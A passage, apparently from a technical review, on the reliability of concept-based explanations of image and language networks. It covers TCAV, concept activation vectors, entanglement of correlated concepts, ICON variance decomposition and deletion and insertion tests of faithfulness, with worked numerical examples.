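In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network each collection can explain. They discarded the network's last layer and trained a new one on the probe pictures to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer could use all the activations, not only the labelled concepts, but it matched just 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat each figure as an upper limit for any explanation based on that collection. This is reasonable for a surrogate that learns everything from the probe pictures. TCAV is less restricted, because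 it takes only the direction from them and gets the gradient from the network itself.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

If an explanation links "bathroom" to toilets, a reader will probably assume that the network recognises toilets and uses them to identify bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such concepts are easier to recognise than the classes they explain.

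The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts from the activations of an ImageNet network, and compared the classifiers' average precision with that of the scene network on its own classes. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the concept above the others. The researchers adjusted it to compare rare and common concepts. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

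They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes, according to a method called interpretable basis decomposition. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For bathrooms and kitchens, all five were harder:

| Scene | Its average precision | Concepts used to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 43.3% | toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1%, screen door 9.6% |
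| Kitchen | 33.9% | work surface 24.8%, stove 18.2%, cabinet 10.3%, refrigerator 8.8%, doorframe 2.8% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn. This seems too strict, because several unreliable cues can be reliable together. If a network detects toilets, showers and bathtubs half the time each, and misses them independently, it would still detect at least one of them in seven out of eight bathrooms that contain all three. The comparison between concepts and scenes also favours the scenes, because the scene network had learned its features for recognising scenes, whereas the concept classifiers had to use features learned for another task.

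The low figures are still a good reason to distrust the names of some directions. If a classifier can hardly find screen doors, the direction labelled "screen door" may mostly represent something easier to detect, such as bathrooms in general.

### Negative examples and opposites

The negative set affects a CAV as much as the positive set does. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the choice of negative examples is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked its influence. Suppose two analysts compute a CAV as the difference of means, using the same striped pictures, whose activations average (3, 2). If one analyst's negative pictures average (1, 2) and the other's average (2, 0), the two CAVs point along (2, 0) and (1, 2), which are 63° apart, yet both analysts would call their vector "striped". In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma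 audit, changing the negative set changed what the CAVs seemed to represent.

A badly chosen negative set can produce a direction that passes every automatic check. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) studied how concepts such as credibility and negation develop through the layers of language models. The method takes pairs of texts written by language models, one that expresses the concept and one that should not, and computes the difference of means.

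In a related study, 31 people gave 540 usable ratings of pairs for 17 concepts. Fourteen concepts passed the check, although only 66% of the rated pairs were clean on the first pass. Moral valence did worst, with none of its ten pairs clean. Its pairs contrasted morally positive texts with morally negative ones, so both texts in each pair expressed the concept. Similarly, an analyst who contrasted hot with cold to find a direction for "mentions temperature" would get a direction for heat instead.

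The pairs for moral valence nevertheless gave a stable direction. Henry also describes it as causally active, but only in the narrow sense that removing it from the activations made the two groups of texts harder to tell apart. Part of that effect follows from the procedure, because the direction is the difference between the two groups' averages. Only the effect that carries through to the final layer is informative. In a pilot test, removing concept directions also changed the predicted next words in 27 of 28 models, but the effect was no greater in the layers where the concepts were easiest to separate than in matched control layers.

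The direction therefore represented whether a text was morally positive or negative, rather than whether it had moral content at all. The raters found this mistake by reading the pairs. Repeating the analysis with the same pairs would have given the same direction, and classification accuracy would not have revealed the mistake either, since a classifier can separate opposites perfectly.

### Can a CAV mean the same thing in two layers?

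An analyst usually wants to know about the whole network, but a TCAV score belongs to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues therefore asked when CAVs from two layers have the same effect. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations *a*₁ of an earlier layer into the activations *a*₂ of a later one. The CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

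Adding the concept in the earlier layer and then running the network up to the later layer must give the same activations as adding the concept directly in the later layer.

This rarely holds, because most networks contain steps that are not linear, such as setting negative activations to zero. If *v*₁ raises an activation by 1 just before this step, the effect on the next layer depends on where the activation started:

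| Activation before | Activation after adding 1 | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single *v*₂ can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, if *f* is smooth, consistent vectors require it to have the form

*f*(*a*) = *g*(*a*) + *Ma* + *b*

where *M* is a matrix, *b* is a constant and *g* is a periodic function that repeats exactly after each step of *v*₁. Such a step leaves *g* unchanged and moves the rest by *Mv*₁. The change is therefore the same for every input, and *v*₂ has to equal *Mv*₁. A purely linear *f* meets the condition, because a constant *g* counts as periodic. Otherwise, the network would have to compute a periodic function whose period happened to match the CAV. The researchers consider this possible in principle but unlikely.

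They also measured how far real CAVs are from being consistent, using steps of about 1% of the typical activation length. For stripes, ordinary CAVs from two late layers of a ResNet-50 matched each other better than random vectors did. But some error remained even when the researchers optimised *v*₂ to match *v*₁ as closely as possible.

The definition is stricter than TCAV requires, because TCAV counts only signs. Two CAVs can fail to meet the definition for every photograph and still give the same score. The proof shows that the vectors are very unlikely to be equivalent, but it doesn't show that an analyst will draw different conclusions from them, because those conclusions depend on the scores.

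### Contradictory scores in the Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a collection of synthetic images, to study such questions with known answers. In the standard version, each image contains four objects, each with one of six colours, one of five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus or cross) and one of three textures (solid, spots or stripes). Size, brightness and position also vary. The researchers can change which combinations occur, both in the images used to train a network and in those used to fit CAVs.

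There is a class for every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. To recognise a striped triangle, a network has to detect that the same object is both striped and triangular. A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new images. The researchers argue that a network this accurate must be using the concepts correctly, so they know how each concept should affect each class. Knowing this does not tell them what each layer should contain.

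For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Linear classifiers recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so the layers clearly encoded them. A cross is not a square, so its influence should be negative or absent, and the positive score in the earlier layer looks wrong. An analyst of an ordinary network would not know what result to expect and could not tell which layer's score was right.

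The ResNet-50 was a less extreme example. In a late layer, stripes seemed to make the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. In earlier layers, the same classes seemed insensitive to stripes, although the classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in all of these layers. An analyst who tested only one layer could have reported either result, depending on the layer.

### How often do layers disagree?

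Nicolson and colleagues also measured how common such disagreements are. For each combination of concept and class, they counted the layers in which the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. The layer consistency score is

|2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

It is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a seven-to-one split gives 0.75 and a six-to-two split gives 0.5.

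| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet results cover 16 concepts, 6 classes and the last eight convolutional layers suitable for TCAV in the ResNet-50. The layers agree far more often than they would by chance. If a coin toss decided the side for each of the eight layers, the mean score would be 0.27 and about 93% of scores would be 0.5 or less. But in about one ImageNet case in seven, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the CAVs for a concept use the same positive examples.

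The consistency score ignores how far apart the TCAV scores are. If the random average is 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing, while 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing. *E-TCAV* (2026) proposes a measure for pairs of layers that takes the size of the difference into account. For each concept, it subtracts the difference between the two TCAV scores from 1, then averages the results over all concepts. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give an agreement of 0.52, while 0.49 and 0.51 give 0.98. Agreement on this measure can therefore be high even when the reported direction of a concept's influence changes between layers.

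### Different layers, different aspects of a concept

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that CAVs from different layers represent different aspects of the same concept. If so, contradictory scores from two layers could both be correct, because each score would concern a different aspect.

Their evidence comes from DeepDream, which starts with noise and changes the image step by step, in this case to make the network's activations line up with a CAV. For the concept "car", the images from earlier layers contained many box-like shapes but no recognisable cars, while those from later layers showed whole sections of cars. This difference between layers might also explain the contradictory scores for crosses. In the earlier layer, the CAV might partly represent straight edges and corners, which squares also have, while the later layer might distinguish the shapes more clearly. Nobody has tested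 this explanation, and a person still has to judge what the DeepDream images show.

In language models, directions from different layers can be compared because each layer adds to a shared list of numbers. Henry looked at 34 cases in which a concept was easy to separate at two depths. The mean cosine similarity between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions, so the two were related but far from identical. The data do not show whether the model has two separate versions of the concept or one direction that turns gradually. Henry had predicted that the shallow directions would be closer to the representations of individual words, but a test showed no difference.

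If layers represent different aspects of a concept, a claim such as "stripes favour zebras" is incomplete without the layer, and "stripes" may be too broad a name for what the CAV represents in that layer.

*GCAV* (2025) instead builds one global vector for each concept, converts it back into a direction for each layer, and computes the TCAV scores as usual. This is meant to keep the meaning of the concept the same across layers. However, the method itself then produces some of the agreement between layers, so that agreement provides less independent support for the explanation. A shared vector could also hide real differences in how the layers treat a concept.

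### Where the concept appears in the picture

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. In an image layer, the CAV has separate weights for each position, so it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general.

Nicolson and colleagues detect this by calculating the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Suppose a layer has two positions with two activations each, and the CAV is (0.48, 0.64) on the left and (0.36, 0.48) on the right. The spatial norms are 0.8 and 0.6, so the left counts for somewhat more. A norm near zero would mean the position contributed almost nothing to the sensitivity. The researchers use the length because averaging could cancel out large positive and negative weights.

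When the concept appeared all over the example images, the spatial norms averaged over 30 CAVs were even across the image. But each CAV had its own pattern, which changed with the random images, so a single CAV may favour some positions by accident. When the Elements images had red objects only on the left or only on the right, the norms followed the location of the objects.

Spatial norms can expose a bias in the examples. In the melanoma network, the norms for clinical signs were highest in the centre, where the mole is, and in the earlier layers those for dark corners were highest in the corners. The norms for dark borders were high mainly at the top, which suggested that the CAV would represent borders elsewhere poorly. The researchers therefore added flipped copies of the examples, but the norms changed very little, so the network itself may encode dark borders unevenly.

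CAVs of this kind can also test whether a network is translation invariant, meaning that its response to a concept does not depend on the concept's position. People often assume that convolutional networks are translation invariant because they apply the same filters everywhere in a picture. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high TCAV scores, but the scores for the same concepts on the right were often not significantly different from those of random CAVs.

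The test correctly showed that the network was not translation invariant for these concepts, since the task required it to use their position. A vision transformer, which does not rely on convolutional filters, showed a similar but much smaller difference. Equal scores on the left and right would not be enough to show that a network ignores position, because the concept's effect could still be stronger on one side.

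The researchers could not move the concept within ordinary photographs, so they covered either the middle or the edges with grey. For some ImageNet classes, including anemone fish, one version of a concept scored above the random average and the other below it. This suggests that position matters in photographs too, but the grey areas may have distorted the scores, as grey padding did in the study of skin tissue.

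### Altered examples

Because an explanation depends on a small set of examples, someone could alter the examples to change the explanation without changing the network. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to the concept pictures can make an important concept look unimportant, or an irrelevant one look important. For example, stripes could seem irrelevant to zebras, and corgis could seem important to honeycombs. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated a different attack that exploits the influence of the negative examples.

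Brown and Kvinge repeated their analysis with 70 sets of random pictures and the effect persisted, so a significance test over repeated runs would not reveal the manipulation. An auditor is more likely to notice it by independently collecting a second set of examples and comparing the results.

Explanations can also change without any intent to mislead. In the same experiments, adding random noise to the concept pictures shifted the TCAV scores. Poor scans or heavily compressed photographs might have a similar effect.

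## Can a score tell a concept the network uses from one that is only correlated with it?

Pictures collected to show one concept usually show others too. Photographs of grassland contain more animals than random photographs do, so a CAV for "grass" may also point towards animals, a problem called entanglement. Entanglement can give a high TCAV score to a concept that the network ignores, and collecting more pictures of the same kind does not help.

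### A perfect score for an unused concept

Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 and grass raises the second by 1. The zebra logit is equal to the first activation, so grass has no effect on it. An analyst collects pictures of grass, 60% of which happen to show a zebra, and a set of random pictures with neither grass nor stripes. On average, the grass pictures are 0.6 higher on the first activation and 1.0 higher on the second, so the difference of means is

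*m*₊ − *m*₋ = (0.6, 1.0)

The gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 0) for every photograph, so the sensitivity is always 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.0 = 0.6, or 0.51 after the CAV is scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score for grass is 1.0.

A new set of random pictures changes the vector slightly but leaves its first entry well above zero, so the score is 1.0 in every run. Random CAVs in this layer score 0 or 1 about equally often, so a t-test would find a highly significant difference between their scores and those of the grass CAV. The score is calculated correctly, since a step along this vector does raise the zebra logit, but only because the vector labelled "grass" also has a stripe component.

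Trained networks can behave in the same way. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction for two images that differed only in the bar's colour, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When the researchers made both colours equally common in each class, TCAV gave colour no importance, so the correlation is the likely reason for the high score.

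### Red and triangles

To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues used a simpler version of their synthetic Elements images, with three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained one network on each of three collections and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

| Collection | Which combinations occur | Cosine similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All, equally often | No positive association |
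| 2 | Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| 3 | All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Nearly as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". With the first collection, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. With the second, red did too, although the label depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images containing striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the score for red was misleading.

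The network's accuracy does not prove that it ignored red. In the second collection, every red object is a triangle, so a network could recognise red triangles by their colour and the others by their shape, and still get all 2,374 images right. Its success on blue and green triangles shows only that it did not need red to recognise a triangle. A better test would be to show it a red striped square, which never occurs in this collection. If the network labelled it a striped triangle, the high score for red would be correct.

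A negative similarity between two CAVs is, on its own, weak evidence about how the network treats the two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues found negative similarities between the CAVs for different colours. They interpret this as something the network has encoded, since an object has only one colour and the CAV for red therefore also means "not green" and "not blue". But arithmetic alone would produce much the same result. Suppose the colours are equally common and each CAV is the average for one colour minus the average for all. These differences must add up to zero, so if they also have equal lengths, the average cosine similarity between two of *k* colours is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. This fits the weaker negative similarities that Nicolson and colleagues found in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, although the formula may not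 hold exactly because their CAVs came from classifiers.

Some links between concepts come from the choice of example photographs. For an ImageNet network, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for bicycles, roads and hedges. Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road. An analyst could replace those pictures, but other links, such as the one between blue and the sky, are harder to avoid.

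### Dividing a layer's variance among all the concepts

A CAV is calculated for one concept at a time, so the calculation can't separate grass from the zebras standing on it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing all the concepts together. ICON ("independent canonical concepts") calculates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome, which is the label the network learned to predict, such as "melanoma".

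The analyst needs pictures that the network was not trained on, each labeled for every concept. Let *H* be the table of activations and *C* the table of concept labels, each with one row per picture. *C* also has a column for the outcome. The analyst rescales every column in both tables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The first step is partial least squares, a statistical method for linking two tables with many correlated columns. It looks for one weighted sum of the activations and one weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible:

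maximise Cov(*Hu*, *Cv*), where |*u*| = |*v*| = 1

The first pair might link a group of activations to a mixture of mostly stripes and some grass. The method then subtracts from each table the part that its half of the pair accounts for, and searches what remains for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

The second step divides the variance of each *Hu* among the original concepts. The analyst predicts *Hu* from the concepts by regression, adding them one at a time in order of their squared weights in *v*. The first concept is assigned all the variance it can explain, and each later one is assigned only the additional variance it explains. A concept's total is the sum of its shares over all pairs, weighted by how much of the layer's variance each pair covers. The variance that the concepts and the outcome cannot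 explain is a separate share, and all the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the layer's output is a single number that depends only on stripes, and grass has a correlation of 0.6 with stripes in the analyst's pictures. On its own, grass explains 0.6² = 36% of the number's variance. Stripes covary more strongly with the number, so they come first and explain all of the variance. Grass then adds nothing and correctly gets a share of 0.

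### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues tested this on small synthetic images of coloured shapes, using 100 concepts. Fifteen of the concepts influenced the images, and two of these also influenced the label, which made them potential shortcuts. The other 85 had a true importance of zero. Of these, 60 were merely correlated with one of the fifteen, 22 were unrelated to everything, and 3 influenced the label but not the image. The researchers trained 90 networks, varying the layer width, the random starting weights and the strength of the shortcuts. Each audit used 500 images and 30 of the 100 concepts.

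They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that results from varying that concept in the program that generates the images. A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the true ones, after scaling each set to add up to 1. An error of 0.22 means that 22% of the importance is assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
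|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternative in the first row is marginal R², the share of variance that a concept explains on its own. In the other two rows it is partial R², which measures how much the explained share falls when the analyst removes one concept from a regression on all of them. Partial R² did slightly better than ICON at the logit, where there is only one number to explain. In the layer before it, partial R² needed about 5,000 images to get as close to the truth as ICON did with a few hundred. Needing fewer images is an advantage for ICON in medical research, where concept labels are scarce.

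ICON was also much less affected by misleading correlations than linear probes were. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON.

Two features of the simulation favour ICON. First, the true importance is a share of variance, which ICON estimates but probes and CAVs do not. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale partly explains the errors of those methods. Second, and more importantly, the fifteen concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another, so at most one of any two correlated concepts was a real influence. A rule that gives all the shared variance to the stronger concept suits this situation very well. The simulation did not test what happens when a network uses two correlated concepts.

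### A microscope in the skin images

Rane and colleagues next used photographs of skin lesions. They drew a microscope lens into melanoma images and trained ten networks, with the lens in 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of those images. To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on test images with and without it. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the 10% network to 7.0 points for the 90% network. The lens's share of ICON's explanation of the logits rose from about 0 to 43%, so it followed the networks' reliance on the shortcut. These percentages leave out the unexplained variance, which was large. For the 40% network, it was about 42% at the logits and at least roughly 80% in the hidden layers.

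They also checked for false positives by auditing the network that had never seen the lens, using sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, and TCAV scores were high throughout.

In a similar test, the network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma images was given images in which a timestamp often accompanied the lens. The timestamp had not appeared in any network's training images. ICON again stayed below 1%. TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of images with ordinary CAVs, and stayed at about 9% with CAVs computed from the difference of means. Using the difference of means made the TCAV score steadier but did not remove the influence of the lens.

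Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of an object absent from the training data as zero, because the network can't have learned to rely on it. But a network can still react to an unfamiliar object, as the skin-tissue networks did to ACE's grey padding. Adding the lens to test images and recording the change in the logits would show whether its true importance is zero.

### Sex and age in brain scans

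Rane and colleagues then asked whether a network can recognise binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. Their network distinguished weekly binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They audited it with 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure and scanner settings. At the logit, ICON gave sex the largest share and binge drinking almost no additional share. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise sex rather than any effect of alcohol. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge drinking and several health-related concepts highly too, so it left open whether the network had learned sex or an effect of alcohol.

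As an independent check, the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and its accuracy was 53.3%. A rough calculation supports their reading. The correlation between sex and drinking in the first sample was about 0.23. If the sexes and the two groups of drinkers were equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time, so sex could account for all of the first network's accuracy. The second network still did a little better than chance, so there may be a weak signal apart from sex. Because it is a different network, its accuracy is more direct evidence of what can be predicted from the data than of what the first network computed.

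In a second study, the network predicted a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and under 1% to a few other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. A linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex and reaction time. The researchers took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and tested them in two ways.

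For six of the eight concepts, they could assemble a group of people in which the concept was no longer correlated with age. If the network had used the concept to guess age, its error should have increased in that group, but the error changed by less than 0.07 years on average. They could not run this test for employment status, which the probe ranked highest, or for the date of the scan, which ICON ranked highest.

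The other test checked whether the prediction still varied with each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It did for ICON's top three concepts and no others. This supports ICON, although the test measures nearly the same thing as ICON does, which is what a concept adds to the others. Neither test involved editing a scan to see whether the prediction changed.

### Who gets the shared variance?

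When two concepts overlap, the data often do not determine how to divide the variance they both explain. Suppose a logit equals 0.6 times stripes plus 0.5 times grass, both with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The network uses both, and almost equally. The usual methods divide the variance very differently:

| Method | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own (marginal R²) | 84% | 76% |
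| What each adds to the other (partial R²) | 24% | 16% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 54% | 46% |
| Stronger concept first (ICON) | 84% | 16% |

All these figures are correct, but they treat the shared variance, about 60% of the total, differently. Marginal R² counts it twice, partial R² leaves it out, the Shapley value splits it equally and ICON gives it all to stripes. If the two coefficients were swapped, ICON would give 84% to grass. A slightly different sample of pictures could therefore reverse the result when two concepts are nearly tied.

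Rane and colleagues describe their rule as a convention, chosen to reduce false positives when screening for shortcuts. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but a low share does not show that a network ignores a concept. If a hospital's network used both sex and income, and the two were correlated, an auditor could easily overlook the weaker one.

ICON's share of variance also describes what a layer contains, not a concept's causal effect on the output. In the example with two activations, the zebra logit ignores the second activation, yet ICON would give stripes and grass half of the layer's variance each if they were uncorrelated in the auditing pictures. Similarly, in the skin images, early layers encoded the microscope lens even in the network that had not learned to use it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers up to the logit.

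A large share at the logit means that the output varies with the concept in the auditing pictures, but this could be a side effect of something missing from the list. If nobody had labelled stripes in the first ICON example, grass would receive 36% of the variance and 64% would be unexplained. Such a large remainder is a useful warning that neither TCAV nor a probe provides, but it does not identify what is missing. It also grows if the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. Rane and colleagues advise auditors to confirm ICON's findings with targeted tests.

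### Better negatives, orthogonal vectors and matched pictures

Analysts who want to keep using CAVs can try to choose examples that separate the concepts. In the grass example, random pictures were a poor negative set because they contained no zebras. If 60% of the negative pictures also showed zebras, the difference of means would be (0, 1.0) and the sensitivity to grass would be zero.

An unsuitable negative set can create new entanglement. In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma audit, CAVs for medical signs were only 50 to 65% accurate with random negatives. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the researchers instead used pictures in which the sign was absent. But the new CAV for regular blood vessels was similar only to the one for irregular blood vessels (0.11), and had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The researchers suspect that the shared negative set caused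 this, and concluded that neither version of the medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The similarity makes sense if both vectors partly represent "visible blood vessels". An analyst interested in regularity could use irregular vessels as the negative set for regular ones.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust the vectors instead of the pictures. They fit the CAVs for all the concepts together and add a penalty for any pair that is not at right angles:

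total loss = CAV loss + α |*VV*ᵀ − *I*|²

Each row of *V* is a CAV, so the entries of *VV*ᵀ are the cosine similarities between the CAVs. If the CAVs were all at right angles to each other, *VV*ᵀ would equal the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested this on photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. The original CAV for "necktie" was entangled with "moustache", since both occur mostly in pictures of men. When they used it in an image generator to add a necktie, moustaches and glasses also appeared. The adjusted CAV added the necktie with much less effect on the face.

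A second test measured how much removing a shortcut harmed the network's accuracy. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and often put a white box in the pictures with a timestamp. When they used the original CAV to remove the timestamp's direction from the activations, the network became much less accurate on clean pictures. With the adjusted CAV, it did well on pictures with and without the timestamp.

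These tests show that the adjusted vectors can be more useful, but being at right angles to each other does not guarantee that each vector represents the concept it is named after. Most CAVs detected their concepts about as well as before, but some got worse, especially the one for "young". When α was very large, detection was much worse overall, probably because the vectors were then at right angles but otherwise arbitrary.

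The adjustment can also distort a correct vector. Suppose the CAV for stripes is exactly (1, 0), because the analyst used close-up pictures of striped cloth, while the CAV for grass is still (0.6, 1.0). The two are 59° apart. If the penalty turns both by the same amount until they are at right angles, the vector for stripes becomes (0.96, −0.27) and the one for grass becomes (0.27, 0.96). The sensitivity to grass falls from 0.51 to 0.27 but stays positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score remains 1.0.

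Matching deals with the correlation more directly, by comparing examples that differ in one concept and agree on the others. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept explanations of language models, includes two ways to match texts. For each text, both find the three most similar texts that have a different value for the concept in question. One measures similarity by the overall meaning of the texts, and the other by their remaining concepts. A strict form of the second requires all the other concepts to agree, and allows a single mismatch only if there is no perfect match. The benchmark uses a separate language model to predict each text's concepts, so its mistakes can produce pairs that match in their predicted concepts but not in their actual ones.

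For CAVs, this means comparing pictures of grass with pictures of bare ground, where the same proportion of each set contains zebras. The analyst has to know which concepts tend to accompany grass and find enough pictures of the rarer combinations. Goyal and colleagues suggest creating the missing pictures with an image generator that changes one concept and keeps the rest. They warn that the generator may have learned the same correlations and might, for instance, add cars whenever it draws a bicycle.

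In the third collection of Elements images, red and triangle only occur together, so there are no pictures to match. ICON would have two identical columns of labels and no basis for putting one before the other. The penalty could force the two vectors apart, but nothing in the pictures would determine which of them was red. An analyst would need a picture from outside the collection, such as a blue triangle, to find out which concept the network responds to.

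## How is faithfulness measured, and which measures can be trusted?

Showing the network a blue triangle would answer only one question about one pair of concepts, but researchers who compare explanation methods want a score that covers many concepts and pictures. They don't agree on how to compute it. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reviewed the main methods for extracting concepts and found that each had come with its own measure of faithfulness, and nobody had compared the measures.

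### A definition with a tolerance

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance. An intervention is a change to the input or the activations, such as masking a word or removing a concept. The definition has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict the effect of every intervention in the set:

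|Δ*h* − Δ*ĥ*| ≤ ξ

Here Δ*h* is the change in the logit that the intervention causes, Δ*ĥ* is the change predicted from the explanation's scores, and ξ is the tolerance.

For example, an explanation might attribute 3 units of the zebra logit to stripes and 2 to the mane. If removing the stripes lowers the logit by 2.7 and removing the mane lowers it by 1.8, the errors are 0.3 and 0.2, so the explanation is faithful at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1. Removing both might lower the logit by 7 instead of the predicted 5, because each feature partly compensates when only the other is removed. That error is 2, so the explanation is not faithful at 0.5 if the set of tested removals includes joint ones.

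A sensitivity can accurately predict the effect of changing a concept very slightly but be badly wrong about the effect of removing it. A TCAV score is even harder to test this way, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities and so doesn't give a specific value for Δ*ĥ*.

The second condition, validity, is more contentious. It requires that the model's training prepared it for the altered states. Madsen and colleagues argue that a model's response to an unfamiliar input reflects extrapolation, not the role of whatever was removed. The worry is reasonable, but the condition excludes most explanations of existing networks, because those networks weren't trained on activations with concepts removed. The researchers work at Guide Labs, and their paper presents a language model that the company built to meet such conditions.

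An explanation may perfectly predict the effect of changing a variable even when the variable's label is incomplete. For example, a variable labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. Most faithfulness scores test only the predicted effects, not the labels.

### Deleting and inserting concepts

The most common measure is the deletion test. The analyst ranks the concepts by importance, removes them one after another from the activations, and records the network's accuracy after each step. If accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 20% and then 10% as three concepts are removed, the average loss is 77 percentage points. Another ranking of the same concepts might give 90%, 60% and 10%, an average loss of 47 points. The first ranking would then be better at identifying the concepts the network relies on. In an insertion test, the analyst instead adds the concepts to blank activations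 and records how quickly accuracy recovers.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, used both tests to evaluate a new extraction method. They start from non-negative matrix factorisation, as ICE and CRAFT do, and point out that a close reconstruction of the activations can still change the network's predictions. In one class, trains, the network recognised only 40% of the pictures from CRAFT's reconstructions, although it had labelled all the originals correctly. FACE therefore adds a penalty:

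loss = ½|*A* − *UV*|² + λ KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalizes differences between *p* and *q*, the class probabilities from the original and the reconstructed activations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *p* and *q* are equal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The ImageNet comparison used 10,000 correctly classified pictures from ten classes, with 25 concepts per class. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

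| Network and pictures | Test | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Deletion | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| | Insertion | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | Deletion | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| | Insertion | 0.916 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| ResNet-34, celebrity faces | Deletion | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| | Insertion | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.971 |

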